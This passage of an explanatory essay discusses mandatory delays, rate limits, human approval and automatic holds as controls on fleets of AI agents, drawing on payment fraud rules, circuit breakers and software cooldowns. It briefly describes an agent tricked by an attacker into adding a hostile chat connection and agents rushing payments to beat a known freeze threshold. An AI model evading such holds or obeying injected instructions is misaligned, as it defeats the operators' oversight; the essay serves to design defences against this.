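Holding an action before it happens requires no safe state, because nothing has changed yet. Designers still have to predict which actions to hold, but they can list "delete", "pay" and "publish" without predicting why a particular deletion will go wrong. These lists can have gaps, as Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did in the case of the false police tip.

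Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. This objection is strong if all 200 of an agent's daily actions have to wait for approval, but much weaker if only two do.

### Who can impose a wait

The power to make an agent wait depends on who controls the systems it uses. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents involved.

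Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent and can delay any action for as long as it likes. Its software can approve low-risk, reversible actions and send high-impact or irreversible ones to a person. The example fleet belongs in this tier as long as its agents deal only with one another and the company's own systems.

In "federated governance", agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, for instance in an online marketplace. Each company can pause its own agent before the agent agrees to a deal. After that, reversing the deal requires the other side's cooperation, a dispute process or the courts. The marketplace operator can give everyone more time by requiring a clearance period before deals become final. Reid and colleagues also suggest mandatory delays before agents' market transactions.

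They give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. With a clearance period, the company could have checked the deal against the corrected limit and cancelled it.

In "open environments", agents deal with strangers and no central authority governs them all. A company can still make its own agents wait, or allow them to use only services it trusts. But if a failure spreads through shared services, no single operator can stop it. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who tried to halt everything might lack legal protection for doing so.

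A legislature could require everyone who deploys an agent to build in a delay, but a regulator would then have to find the people who ignored the rule. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Payments may be easier to control. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the buyer's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. The banks could delay an agent's payment even if nobody supervised the merchant.

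A company can move between tiers without noticing. A customer-service agent built to talk to people will deal with outside agents once customers start sending their own. Attackers can also lure an agent out of a governed system. In a demonstration, the security company Zenity Labs tricked an agent into adding a chat connection through which the agent took messages from an attacker's bot. A marketplace's clearance period doesn't cover deals an agent makes elsewhere, so the company running the agent should also enforce its own wait at the point where payments, messages and files leave its systems.

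## Setting a mandatory delay

Anyone who imposes a delay on certain actions must also decide how the delay works and when it ends. Delays now in use range from 350 microseconds on a stock exchange to a week or more for newly published software. In the successful ones, a person or program does something useful before the time runs out, but they have little else in common.

### Four kinds of friction

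A fixed delay holds each action for a set time. A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent may take in a given period. Batching collects actions and carries them out together at set times. Required human approval holds an action until a person approves it, so the wait lasts as long as that person takes.

Suppose a purchasing agent starts ordering one faulty payment a second. Staff notice after ten minutes and cancel every payment that has not yet been sent.

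| Rule | Faulty payments that leave |
|---|---|
| No friction | 600 |
| Fixed delay of one hour | 0 |
| Rate limit of ten payments a minute | 100 |
| Half-hourly batches, if the fault starts just after a batch | 0 |
| Half-hourly batches, if the fault starts five minutes before a batch | 300 |
| Human approval | Anywhere from 0 to 600, depending on the approver |

In this example, the fixed delay stops every bad payment, but it also makes the company's good payments an hour late. A rate limit doesn't slow an agent that stays below it, so it suits agents that normally work slowly and speed up when they fail, but it doesn't protect against a single ruinous payment.

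Batching also removes the reward for being first. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) describes a simulated stock market for AI agents, with rules modelled on mainland Chinese share trading. Each day opens and closes with a call auction, which sets a single price from all valid orders, so an agent gains nothing by ordering a millisecond before its rivals. Between the auctions, orders trade one at a time, and the earlier of two orders at the same price goes first. The simulation doesn't test whether batching makes the market safer.

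The losses from a rate limit are hard to estimate in advance. In *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a set of tests for compliance controls on trading agents, a simulated trader continually offered to buy and sell. The limit counted the trader's submissions over the previous 30 minutes and locked it out when there were too many. One version of the control cut the average volume traded by 14% in 12-minute sessions (from 60.5 lots to 51.8) and by 75% in one-hour sessions (from 300.6 lots to 74.4). The short sessions ended before the lockout had most of its effect. A company that tried the limit for only 12 minutes would have underestimated the lost volume, so a trial should run for much longer than the period over which the limit counts.

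### Proposals to require friction

In the United States, a rule that slows an agent's posts or messages may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that courts should treat many such rules like bans on using megaphones at night, which restrict when, where or how people speak, whatever they are saying. Courts review these restrictions under "intermediate" scrutiny, which is easier for a government to satisfy than "strict" scrutiny. An hour's delay on every automated post might qualify for intermediate scrutiny, but a delay only on those about elections probably wouldn't, because it depends on content.

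Frischmann and Benesch use "friction-in-design" to mean delays, notices and questions that designers build into digital products. They treat friction as a means to other goals, so a delay needs a purpose beyond slowness. One of their examples is a question that tests whether a user understands what a click will do. That may help a person, but an agent could answer it instantly without its owner learning anything. Frischmann and Benesch also concede that two of their examples are politically unrealistic and would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

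Cohen and colleagues, a group centred on Georgetown University, give delayed trading as an example of a useful restriction. They say it closes off one way to profit from speed but also limits volatility and builds trust in markets.

A market could require a delay between an agent's decision and its action. If an agent decides to buy at noon and the order reaches the market at 12:05, its owner has five minutes to cancel. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes friction that varies with the danger. When monitoring detects a breach of a risk threshold, the system would automatically charge particular fast agents more per transaction or limit how often they can use a service, before resorting to a general halt.

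### What payment delays in the UK achieved

The largest recent experiment with delay concerns payments made by people. Since 30 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have been able to hold an outgoing payment for longer while they investigate possible fraud. Politicians and journalists usually call this a 72-hour power because it extends the ordinary deadline, the end of the next business day, by up to three days. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) gives the resulting maximum as four business days, which is nearly a week if a weekend falls in the middle.

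The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, requires a firm that delays a payment to have reasonable grounds, based on objective facts, to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted dishonestly. An unusual payment justifies asking questions, but it isn't automatically suspicious. The firm must use the time to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police, and must end the delay once it has its answer. It also owes the payer any interest or charges that the delay directly causes, but not the profit on a missed investment.

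The firm chooses whether to use this power, and can use it only on a payment it suspects, so the delay isn't strictly mandatory. But it tests the same idea, that a few days are enough to discover a problem and stop it.

The available results don't isolate the effect of the UK's power to delay payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, studied a refund policy for scams that trick people into sending money themselves. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The evaluation found that the value of these scams over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The power to delay payments began 23 days after the refund requirement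 and was outside the evaluation's scope.

The two measures began in the same month, so monthly figures can hardly separate their effects. There was also no control group, because the refund rule reached firms across the market at about the same time. Frontier Economics credits the rule with at least part of the fall because the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. The refund rule could explain this pattern, since the worst firms faced the largest refunds, but firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve anyway.

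The limited evidence on payment delays suggests that liability gave firms a reason to use them. Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds for risky outgoing payments. Six of the 12 firms that had stayed outside an earlier voluntary refund scheme introduced or changed payment delays, compared with only two of the 11 firms that already refunded customers.

At one firm, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls after staff estimated that refunds could cost £15–20 million a year. The firm built a system that holds a suspicious payment until someone has investigated it, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. It also changed its warnings and detection models, so the lower losses can't be attributed to the hold alone.

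Nobody can yet calculate whether these delays do more good than harm, because the firms didn't provide comparable figures on how many payments they held, for how long, or how many of those payments were legitimate. The evaluation found that after the refund rule began, receiving firms returned only 16% of the value that victims claimed, which shows why it matters to stop money early.

### Shares, software and handguns

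Delays on stock exchanges are far too short for a person to act in. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. In that time its software updates the prices of certain waiting orders, so that a faster trader can't trade at an outdated price.

Small differences in the design of a delay matter. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds but let some traders who post offers avoid it. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that these traders used the delay to withdraw their offers when prices moved elsewhere, which raised costs for other investors. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues at the Bank of Canada, 2018) found no evidence that market-wide trading costs changed. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, which makes both results harder to interpret,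 and neither supports a general claim that delayed trading calms markets.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured how much traders on the London Stock Exchange gain by racing to use outdated prices. They found that these races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and estimated that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. That figure is an estimate of what batching could save, not the result of a trial. Batching also does little about an agent that has misread its instructions, because the agent will submit the same bad order to the auction.

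Software offers a better model for agents, which often install code that strangers have published. Attackers sometimes take over a popular package and release a malicious version. Since September 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has let users set a minimum age for the versions it installs. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Woodruff (2025) looked at ten such attacks. In eight of them, the malicious version was available for less than a week, so users who waited seven days would have avoided it.

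This delay works because security companies scan new packages in the meantime. It would work even if everybody waited, since the scanners can discover an attack without anyone installing the package for real use. However, the delay also postpones security fixes. Exempting them helps, provided that an attacker can't get the exemption by labelling a malicious release as a fix.

Some of the strongest evidence that waiting periods save lives comes from handgun sales. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared American states as they adopted or dropped waiting periods from 1970 onwards. They found that the laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%. As a check, they examined a 1994 federal law that temporarily required a wait in only some states, and again found a reduction.

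Part of that effect comes from buyers calming down, so the study supports a cooling-off period for the person who gives an agent an order. It is much weaker evidence for making the agent wait.

### How a delay can fail

A mandatory delay can hold up an urgent repair. Compound is a lending service that runs on a blockchain, and holders of its tokens vote on changes to its code. In September 2021 they approved an update with an error that let some users collect far too many tokens. Its founder, Robert Leshner, warned that nobody could switch the payments off, because every change had to go through a seven-day process. The delay was meant to protect users from bad changes, but it applied equally to the correction. While the correction was waiting, somebody triggered a routine function that moved about 200,000 more tokens, worth over $60 million, into the pool from which the excess payments were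 being made.

Exempting emergencies creates a different weakness, which an attacker exploited at the blockchain service Beanstalk in April 2022. Beanstalk's ordinary votes took about a week, but a two-thirds majority could pass an emergency proposal after one day. The attacker published a malicious proposal, along with another that donated money to Ukraine. The malicious proposal was public for the whole day, but nobody stopped it. In a single transaction, the attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to obtain the necessary votes, passed the proposal and emptied the service's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

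More readers might have saved Beanstalk, but so might a much shorter delay before newly acquired votes became valid. The attacker had to repay the loan within the same transaction, so a delay of even one minute would have made the loan useless.

Some delays work only while the information they protect stays secret. When security researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they usually tell its developers first and give them time to prepare a fix before announcing the flaw publicly. A longer delay gives developers more time to test the fix, but it also makes a leak more likely. After a leak, delaying the announcement further helps only attackers.

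### People who approve almost everything

People soon approve requests by habit, so requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone uses the delay. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The 93% figure doesn't prove inattention. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer who rejects nothing else will approve 99.9%. Experiments on attention provide better evidence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them repeated computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, but a new colour doesn't give a reviewer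 any more information about the request.

Approval is also weak when the approver is being deceived. Victims of payment scams have, by definition, approved the payment. Firms told Frontier Economics that these customers may ignore warnings or refuse to believe they are being scammed, and that a direct conversation with trained staff often works best. This can take several calls, some lasting hours. One large bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid fraud staff, alongside new detection software. It reported that by 2025 it was detecting 53% of the value of attempted scams before the money left, which is impressive for a hard problem but means that nearly half the value still got through.

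Another firm sent 207% more suspicious payments to investigators each week, and the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%. The extra alerts were almost as productive as the old ones, which suggests the firm had been investigating too few. Having a person approve every routine request is different, because most of those approvals can't prevent anything. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes a more workable arrangement, in which most financial agents act freely within preset limits and people decide only the exceptional cases.

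### Evasion, displacement and honest users

A determined user can often get round friction. If payments above $10,000 have to wait, an agent can make 20 payments of $500. Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters now encourage victims to make several smaller payments instead of one large one. An owner can also evade a limit on each agent by running more agents. On the social network Moltbook, about 17,000 people owned more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A limit of ten actions an hour per agent would have allowed the average owner 880 actions an hour. Limits should therefore apply to an owner's total wherever the owner can be identified.

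WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages show how much friction can achieve when people can easily get around it. The company reduced the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once, eventually to five, but users can still forward the same message again. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effect with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulations, the limits could slow the spread of messages considerably but couldn't stop highly viral ones.

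Whether that counts as failure depends on what happens in the extra time. A fact-checker who needs a day benefits if a rumour takes three days to spread instead of one, but if nobody is checking, the same people just read it later. The result also comes from a model of people in groups, and the limit would probably delay agents less if they can forward messages without tiring.

Activity can also move to places without the friction. While domestic scams in the UK were falling, annual losses to scams that send money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The refund rule doesn't cover these scams. If the rule caused the entire £39 million increase, that increase offset more than half of the £73 million gain. Frontier Economics considers some displacement likely but can't say how much. Scams that send money to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to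 £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

Respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that even if a firm spots a scam, a customer who trusts the fraudster can make the payment through another firm. The FCA encourages firms to share information about delayed payments but doesn't require it.

Much of the burden of a delay falls on honest users, who make most of the payments. Firms told Frontier Economics that they worried most about businesses, because a held payment can disrupt wages, supplies or a property purchase. One provider of payments made directly from bank accounts found that the share of customers completing a payment fell by about ten percentage points after a bank began asking first-time payers to use a card reader. The provider has an interest in fewer checks, and the figure covers only one bank's change. Delays may also do lasting harm to honest users,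 such as a family whose house purchase falls through, while a fraudster who loses one victim can try another.

This objection is strongest against delays that apply to everyone. UK firms mostly reported targeting new, large or otherwise risky payments, and the financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. Targeting also has a drawback, because some firms concentrated their checks on older customers and others they considered vulnerable, so those customers get the most interruptions as well as the most protection.

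### Choosing a length

The following steps use the earlier test for when delay pays, but apply it to each additional hour.

1. Name the check that will happen during the delay and the person or program that will do it. If there isn't one, the right length is zero. The check might be a call to a supplier, a scan of new code or a lawyer's search for a pending case.

2. Measure how long the check takes on a bad day. If staff usually answer in an hour but nobody works on Sunday, a one-hour delay offers no protection on Sunday. The UK rule avoids this by counting business days, at the price of holding some payments over a weekend.

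3. Compare that time with the speed of the harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose borrowing drifts towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. The average time to detect the drift is Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / D). Here Δ is the time between checks, α is the accepted level of false alarms and D measures how much evidence each check provides. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, α = 0.001 and D = 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to slow the agent. With a check every 30 seconds, it takes over 17 minutes. A person who needs five minutes could keep up only if a rate limit made the drift at least 15 times slower.

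4. Put a price on the extra time. Suppose, as in the example fleet, that one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes $50,000 of harm, so that a perfect check would save an average of $50 an action. Each hour of lateness costs $1, and the chances of averting harm below are illustrative.

| Delay | Chance of averting the harm | Saving per action | Cost of lateness | Net gain before paying reviewers |
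|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 4 hours | 40% | $20 | $4 | $16 |
| 1 day | 50% | $25 | $24 | $1 |
| 3 days | 52% | $26 | $72 | −$46 |

Four hours is the best of these choices. If lateness cost only ten cents an hour, a full day would be better. Three days would still be too long, because almost everyone who was going to notice the problem would have done so by then.

5. Decide what may skip the wait. Compound needed a quick way to stop payments, and Beanstalk suffered from a quick way to move funds. An emergency route should therefore let people pause an action or restore an earlier state, but not spend money or grant new powers.

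6. Start with a trial, and record how many actions the delay held, how many a reviewer cancelled and how many harmless ones arrived late. UK payment firms can't supply comparable figures of this kind even now. Cohen and colleagues propose "policy sandboxes", in which a regulator watches a new rule closely and adjusts its settings as results come in. The length of a delay is an obvious setting to adjust. If reviewers make nearly all their cancellations in the first hour, the regulator can shorten a four-hour wait. If they are still finding problems as the time runs out, it should be longer.

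## Designing an automatic hold

A mandatory delay slows every action in a class, including the harmless ones. An automatic hold starts only when an action or a system meets a preset condition, without anyone having to decide. Its designer must choose what triggers the hold, how much it stops, how long it lasts, and who or what releases it. American stock exchanges have been making these choices since 1988 and have revised most of them.

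The trading firm Knight Capital had no working automatic stop on 1 August 2012. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth started running obsolete code. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Staff trying to fix the fault made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

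The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found in 2013 that the account collecting these trades had a $2 million limit. Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic hold at the limit would have started within about a second.

### What triggers the hold

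The simplest trigger is a threshold on a single number. Market-wide trading halts in the US use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts can't start in the last 35 minutes of the day, and each can happen only once a day.

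These thresholds took several attempts to set, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their industry regulator with advisers from large trading firms. The 1988 rule stopped trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then 12%. The exchanges raised this to 350 points in January 1997, but share prices kept rising, and by October 350 points was only 4.5%. That month the rule stopped trading for the first time, though the market had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, starting at 10%. That was too high to trigger a halt during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The current thresholds date from 2012.

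A trigger for AI agents can become outdated in the same way. Exceeding a limit of 5,000 actions an hour might signal trouble in a fleet of 100 agents, but 1,000 agents could exceed it in normal operation.

A trigger based on losses also can't act until losses have occurred. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. Each agent obeyed its own spending cap, but a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, and their combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the owner's limit. With a circuit breaker that stopped the fleet once observed losses reached the limit, the total ended at 1.03 times the limit with no reporting delay, but at 2.2 times with a delay of 50 time steps, which was as long as the buying burst lasted.

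Checking the running total before each purchase kept every run within the limit, but only 14% of the purchases in the burst went through. The check also needs good estimates of how much each purchase could lose. When Mohammadi halved those estimates, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs.

The US rule for individual stocks likewise acts before a bad trade happens. Software blocks trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others. When the best offer to buy or sell reaches the edge of the band under certain conditions, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If traders fill or withdraw the offers at the edge in that time, trading continues normally. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

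Two SEC economists, Moise and Flaherty (2017), found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that most limit states ended within the 15-second wait. The wait therefore avoids many unnecessary pauses. An earlier rule had paused a stock as soon as its price moved 10% in five minutes. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, large stocks paused less often than under that rule and smaller ones more often, but the number of cancelled trades did not fall.

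*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests several triggers for a market of AI agents, including a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. All of these can be measured, but nobody has decades of records showing what is normal, as exchanges do for share prices.

### Counting the false holds

Any trigger will sometimes flag harmless actions. In the example fleet, 1,000 agents take 200,000 actions a day. Of these, 2,000 are hard to reverse, and two of those 2,000 are harmful. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones.

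| The detector checks | False holds a day | Harmful actions held a day | Share of holds that are justified | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions | 20 | 1.9 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| All 200,000 actions | 2,000 | 1.9 | 0.1% | 167 hours |

Checking every action catches no more harm than checking only the 2,000 hard-to-reverse ones, because both harmful actions are among those 2,000. But it creates enough work for 21 full-time reviewers, as many as the company would need to read all 2,000 with no detector. Those reviewers would release about 1,000 harmless actions for each harmful one they saw, and would probably soon be releasing everything.

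At $5 a review, the narrower check costs about $110 a day. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they see, it avoids about $47,500 of harm. Having people read everything costs $10,000 and avoids $40,000 of harm. The narrower check's advantage depends on the detector's assumed accuracy, which a company should measure before relying on the result.

A hold on the whole fleet needs stronger evidence than a hold on one action. If every flag stopped all 1,000 agents, the company would have 20 needless stoppages a day. If the fleet stopped only after five flags in the same clock hour, false flags would stop it about once every 25 days, assuming the flags arrived independently and the agents worked around the clock. False flags often won't be independent, though. When a large supplier changes its invoice layout, for example, the detector may flag all of that supplier's invoices within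 minutes.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

People may change their behaviour before a hold starts if they know what will trigger it. Investors who expect a trading halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and so push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a theoretical model in which Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors compared a market with a circuit breaker to an otherwise identical one without. In the model, a halt is risky for shareholders because they can't respond to news while it lasts. As a halt becomes more likely, some want to hold fewer shares, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall makes a halt even more likely, so the selling accelerates.

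The team then examined trades from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index. Prices became more volatile and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold. China's experience also fits the model. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

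The four US market halts of March 2020 provide contrary evidence. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

The MWCB Working Group, another body made up largely of exchanges, also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell well past 7% after trading resumed and never reached 13%. But the magnet effect concerns selling before a halt, and the 7% halt can't happen twice in a day, so falls after the halt are no evidence about the 7% threshold. The index came close to 13% once, on 16 March, when it fell 12.18% and then stopped falling, which is evidence against a magnet effect at 13%, but only from one case.

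The futures data also have a weakness, because markets that have already fallen a long way are usually volatile whether or not a halt is near. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results across the research. Market-wide halts are very rare, and many older studies used daily prices, which can't reveal a rush to trade in the last few minutes before a halt.

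The dispute remains open, but Chen's advice is sensible either way. He recommends setting thresholds wide enough to allow a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

An AI agent might also rush to act before a hold begins. If its owner wants an invoice paid by five o'clock and the agent can read that payments freeze when the daily total reaches $1 million, it has a reason to pay early. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes withholding details of the monitoring from agents to prevent them from gaming it. Regulators should still see the thresholds, or nobody outside the company will know whether they are reasonable.

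### How much to stop

During the flash crash, one hold appears to have worked well but covered only one product. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-minis, a type of S&P 500 futures contract, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, software at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds.

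The pause was meant to interrupt a chain reaction. Many traders place "stop-loss" orders that sell automatically when the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. During the five-second pause, according to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price recovered, even though the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

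CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the rally. CME has an interest in crediting its own software, but the timing supports the claim, since the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. But this was a single event, and nobody can tell what would have happened without the pause.

Ordinary shares kept trading because the pause didn't cover them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and some shares sold for one cent. The exchanges cancelled the trades that evening.

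Stopping many things separately can also go wrong. *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic* (Bauguess, 2020) reports 1,278 single-stock halts on 24 August 2015 and notes that many stocks struggled to reopen. The SEC found that the halts affected 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three halts each. Many of the funds held baskets of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other, which they can't do when trading in either has stopped.

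A company's agents can depend on one another. If a hold stops the agent that pays suppliers but not the agent that orders goods, deliveries will keep arriving and the company won't be able to pay for them. The hold should cover both agents, or the ordering agent should stop automatically when payments do.

The tiered circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* start with higher charges or rate limits, and the top tier pauses all non-essential agent activity. Somebody would have to decide in advance which activity is essential, since the pause might otherwise stop agents that are restoring a telephone network.

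Broad holds are useful when no individual agent is misbehaving. Reid and colleagues imagine thousands of shopping agents that all switch to one energy supplier after a small price cut. The supplier raises its price in response, and the agents all switch to the next-cheapest one, which does the same. A detector that checks agents individually would find nothing wrong, because each is doing its job properly. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the whole population of agents and pausing or slowing it when too many act in unison.

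Some AI agents already trade shares. Robinhood, an American brokerage, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether the exchanges' single-stock pause would contain such traders. They recorded how three language models traded, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the same way.

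With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived in the same decision cycle. The single-stock pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. A rule that waits 15 seconds before pausing will miss any crash that ends sooner. In another test, without a headline, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%.

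Automatic order freezes and hard loss limits removed both effects. Both controls worked outside the language model, so they didn't have to wait for it to reason, which can be slow. TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, takes more than four minutes to make a decision. These results support placing holds on each agent as well as on the market. Neither this simulation nor Mohammadi's tested a tiered system that moves from higher charges to a general pause.

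### How long to stop

How long a hold should last depends on who needs to act during it. In 2010, a five-second pause gave trading software enough time to submit new orders. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising US regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. People need minutes to read an announcement and reconsider. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, adds that a halt gives the market's infrastructure time to catch up on tasks such as processing trades and collecting money from traders with losing positions.

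Halts have become shorter as technology has improved. The original halts lasted one or two hours, and the exchanges shortened them in 1996 and again in 2012. Long halts can be risky. On 27 October 1997, trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after a 30-minute halt. Investors knew that a slightly larger fall could close the market for the day, and it had closed by 3:30. The MWCB Working Group reports the view that the prospect of closure may have added to the selling.

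The best evidence on 15-minute halts comes from March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 caused four of them in ten days. Losses in the table are measured from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | S&P 500 at its lowest that day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
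| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but the halts were only meant to make trading more orderly, not to stop the decline. The MWCB Working Group found that the second-to-second movement in quoted prices quickly subsided after trading resumed, and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The World Federation of Exchanges also compared trading before and after the halts and found a significant improvement. These comparisons can't show how much the halts helped, because extreme movements tend to subside even without a halt.

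*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences. It compares the change around the halts with the change in a comparison group, which removes movements that affected both. Immediately after trading reopened, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to investors, both rose. Trading volume and purchases of the shares that had fallen most also rose. The study concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market.

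Chen is less convinced that the March halts were necessary. According to Vereckey, Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. His view is consistent with the other results, since a halt can do some good without being necessary. The evidence supports short halts as a tolerable precaution but doesn't establish that they prevent crashes.

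Single-stock pauses offer many more cases. In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Moise studied pauses from January to April 2020, counting each stock once for each day it paused. Prices reversed afterwards in 76% of 311 cases among large stocks and funds and in 79% of 2,539 cases among the rest. She attributed most of the pauses to temporary shortages of buyers or sellers and found that pauses made trading more expensive.

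A pause that prevents people from selling at a price that soon recovers is useful, even if no important news lay behind the price movement. The reversals are therefore weaker candidates for false holds than the other quarter or so, in which the price kept moving in the same direction and the pause only delayed it. A company that reviews its own holds will also have to decide what counts as a mistake, and should do so before it starts counting them.

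### Who or what releases the hold

Most trading halts end after a fixed time, and trading restarts with an auction that sets a single price. Exchanges also stagger the restart. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have reopened five minutes before shares in 15-minute halts, so investors can see a futures price before shares trade again.

A hold that expires after a set time suits a market panic, which may pass, but not a software fault. If a 15-minute timer had stopped Knight Capital's system and then restarted it, the obsolete code would have started sending orders again. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents not resume full operation until someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This is safer when the fault persists, but a hold triggered by mistake would last until a reviewer is free.

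A company could let a hold on reversible actions expire after an hour unless a reviewer extends it, but keep a hold on deleting records or sending money until a reviewer releases it. Whoever releases a hold should have to record why, and those records would also provide data for improving the detector.

Restarting everything at once after a hold can cause a new emergency. If the example fleet works around the clock, it takes about 139 actions a minute, so an hour's hold on the whole fleet leaves about 8,300 actions waiting. If the agents take them all in the next minute, they will work at about 60 times their normal rate and may well trigger the hold again. Spreading the backlog over two hours would keep the rate to 1.5 times normal.

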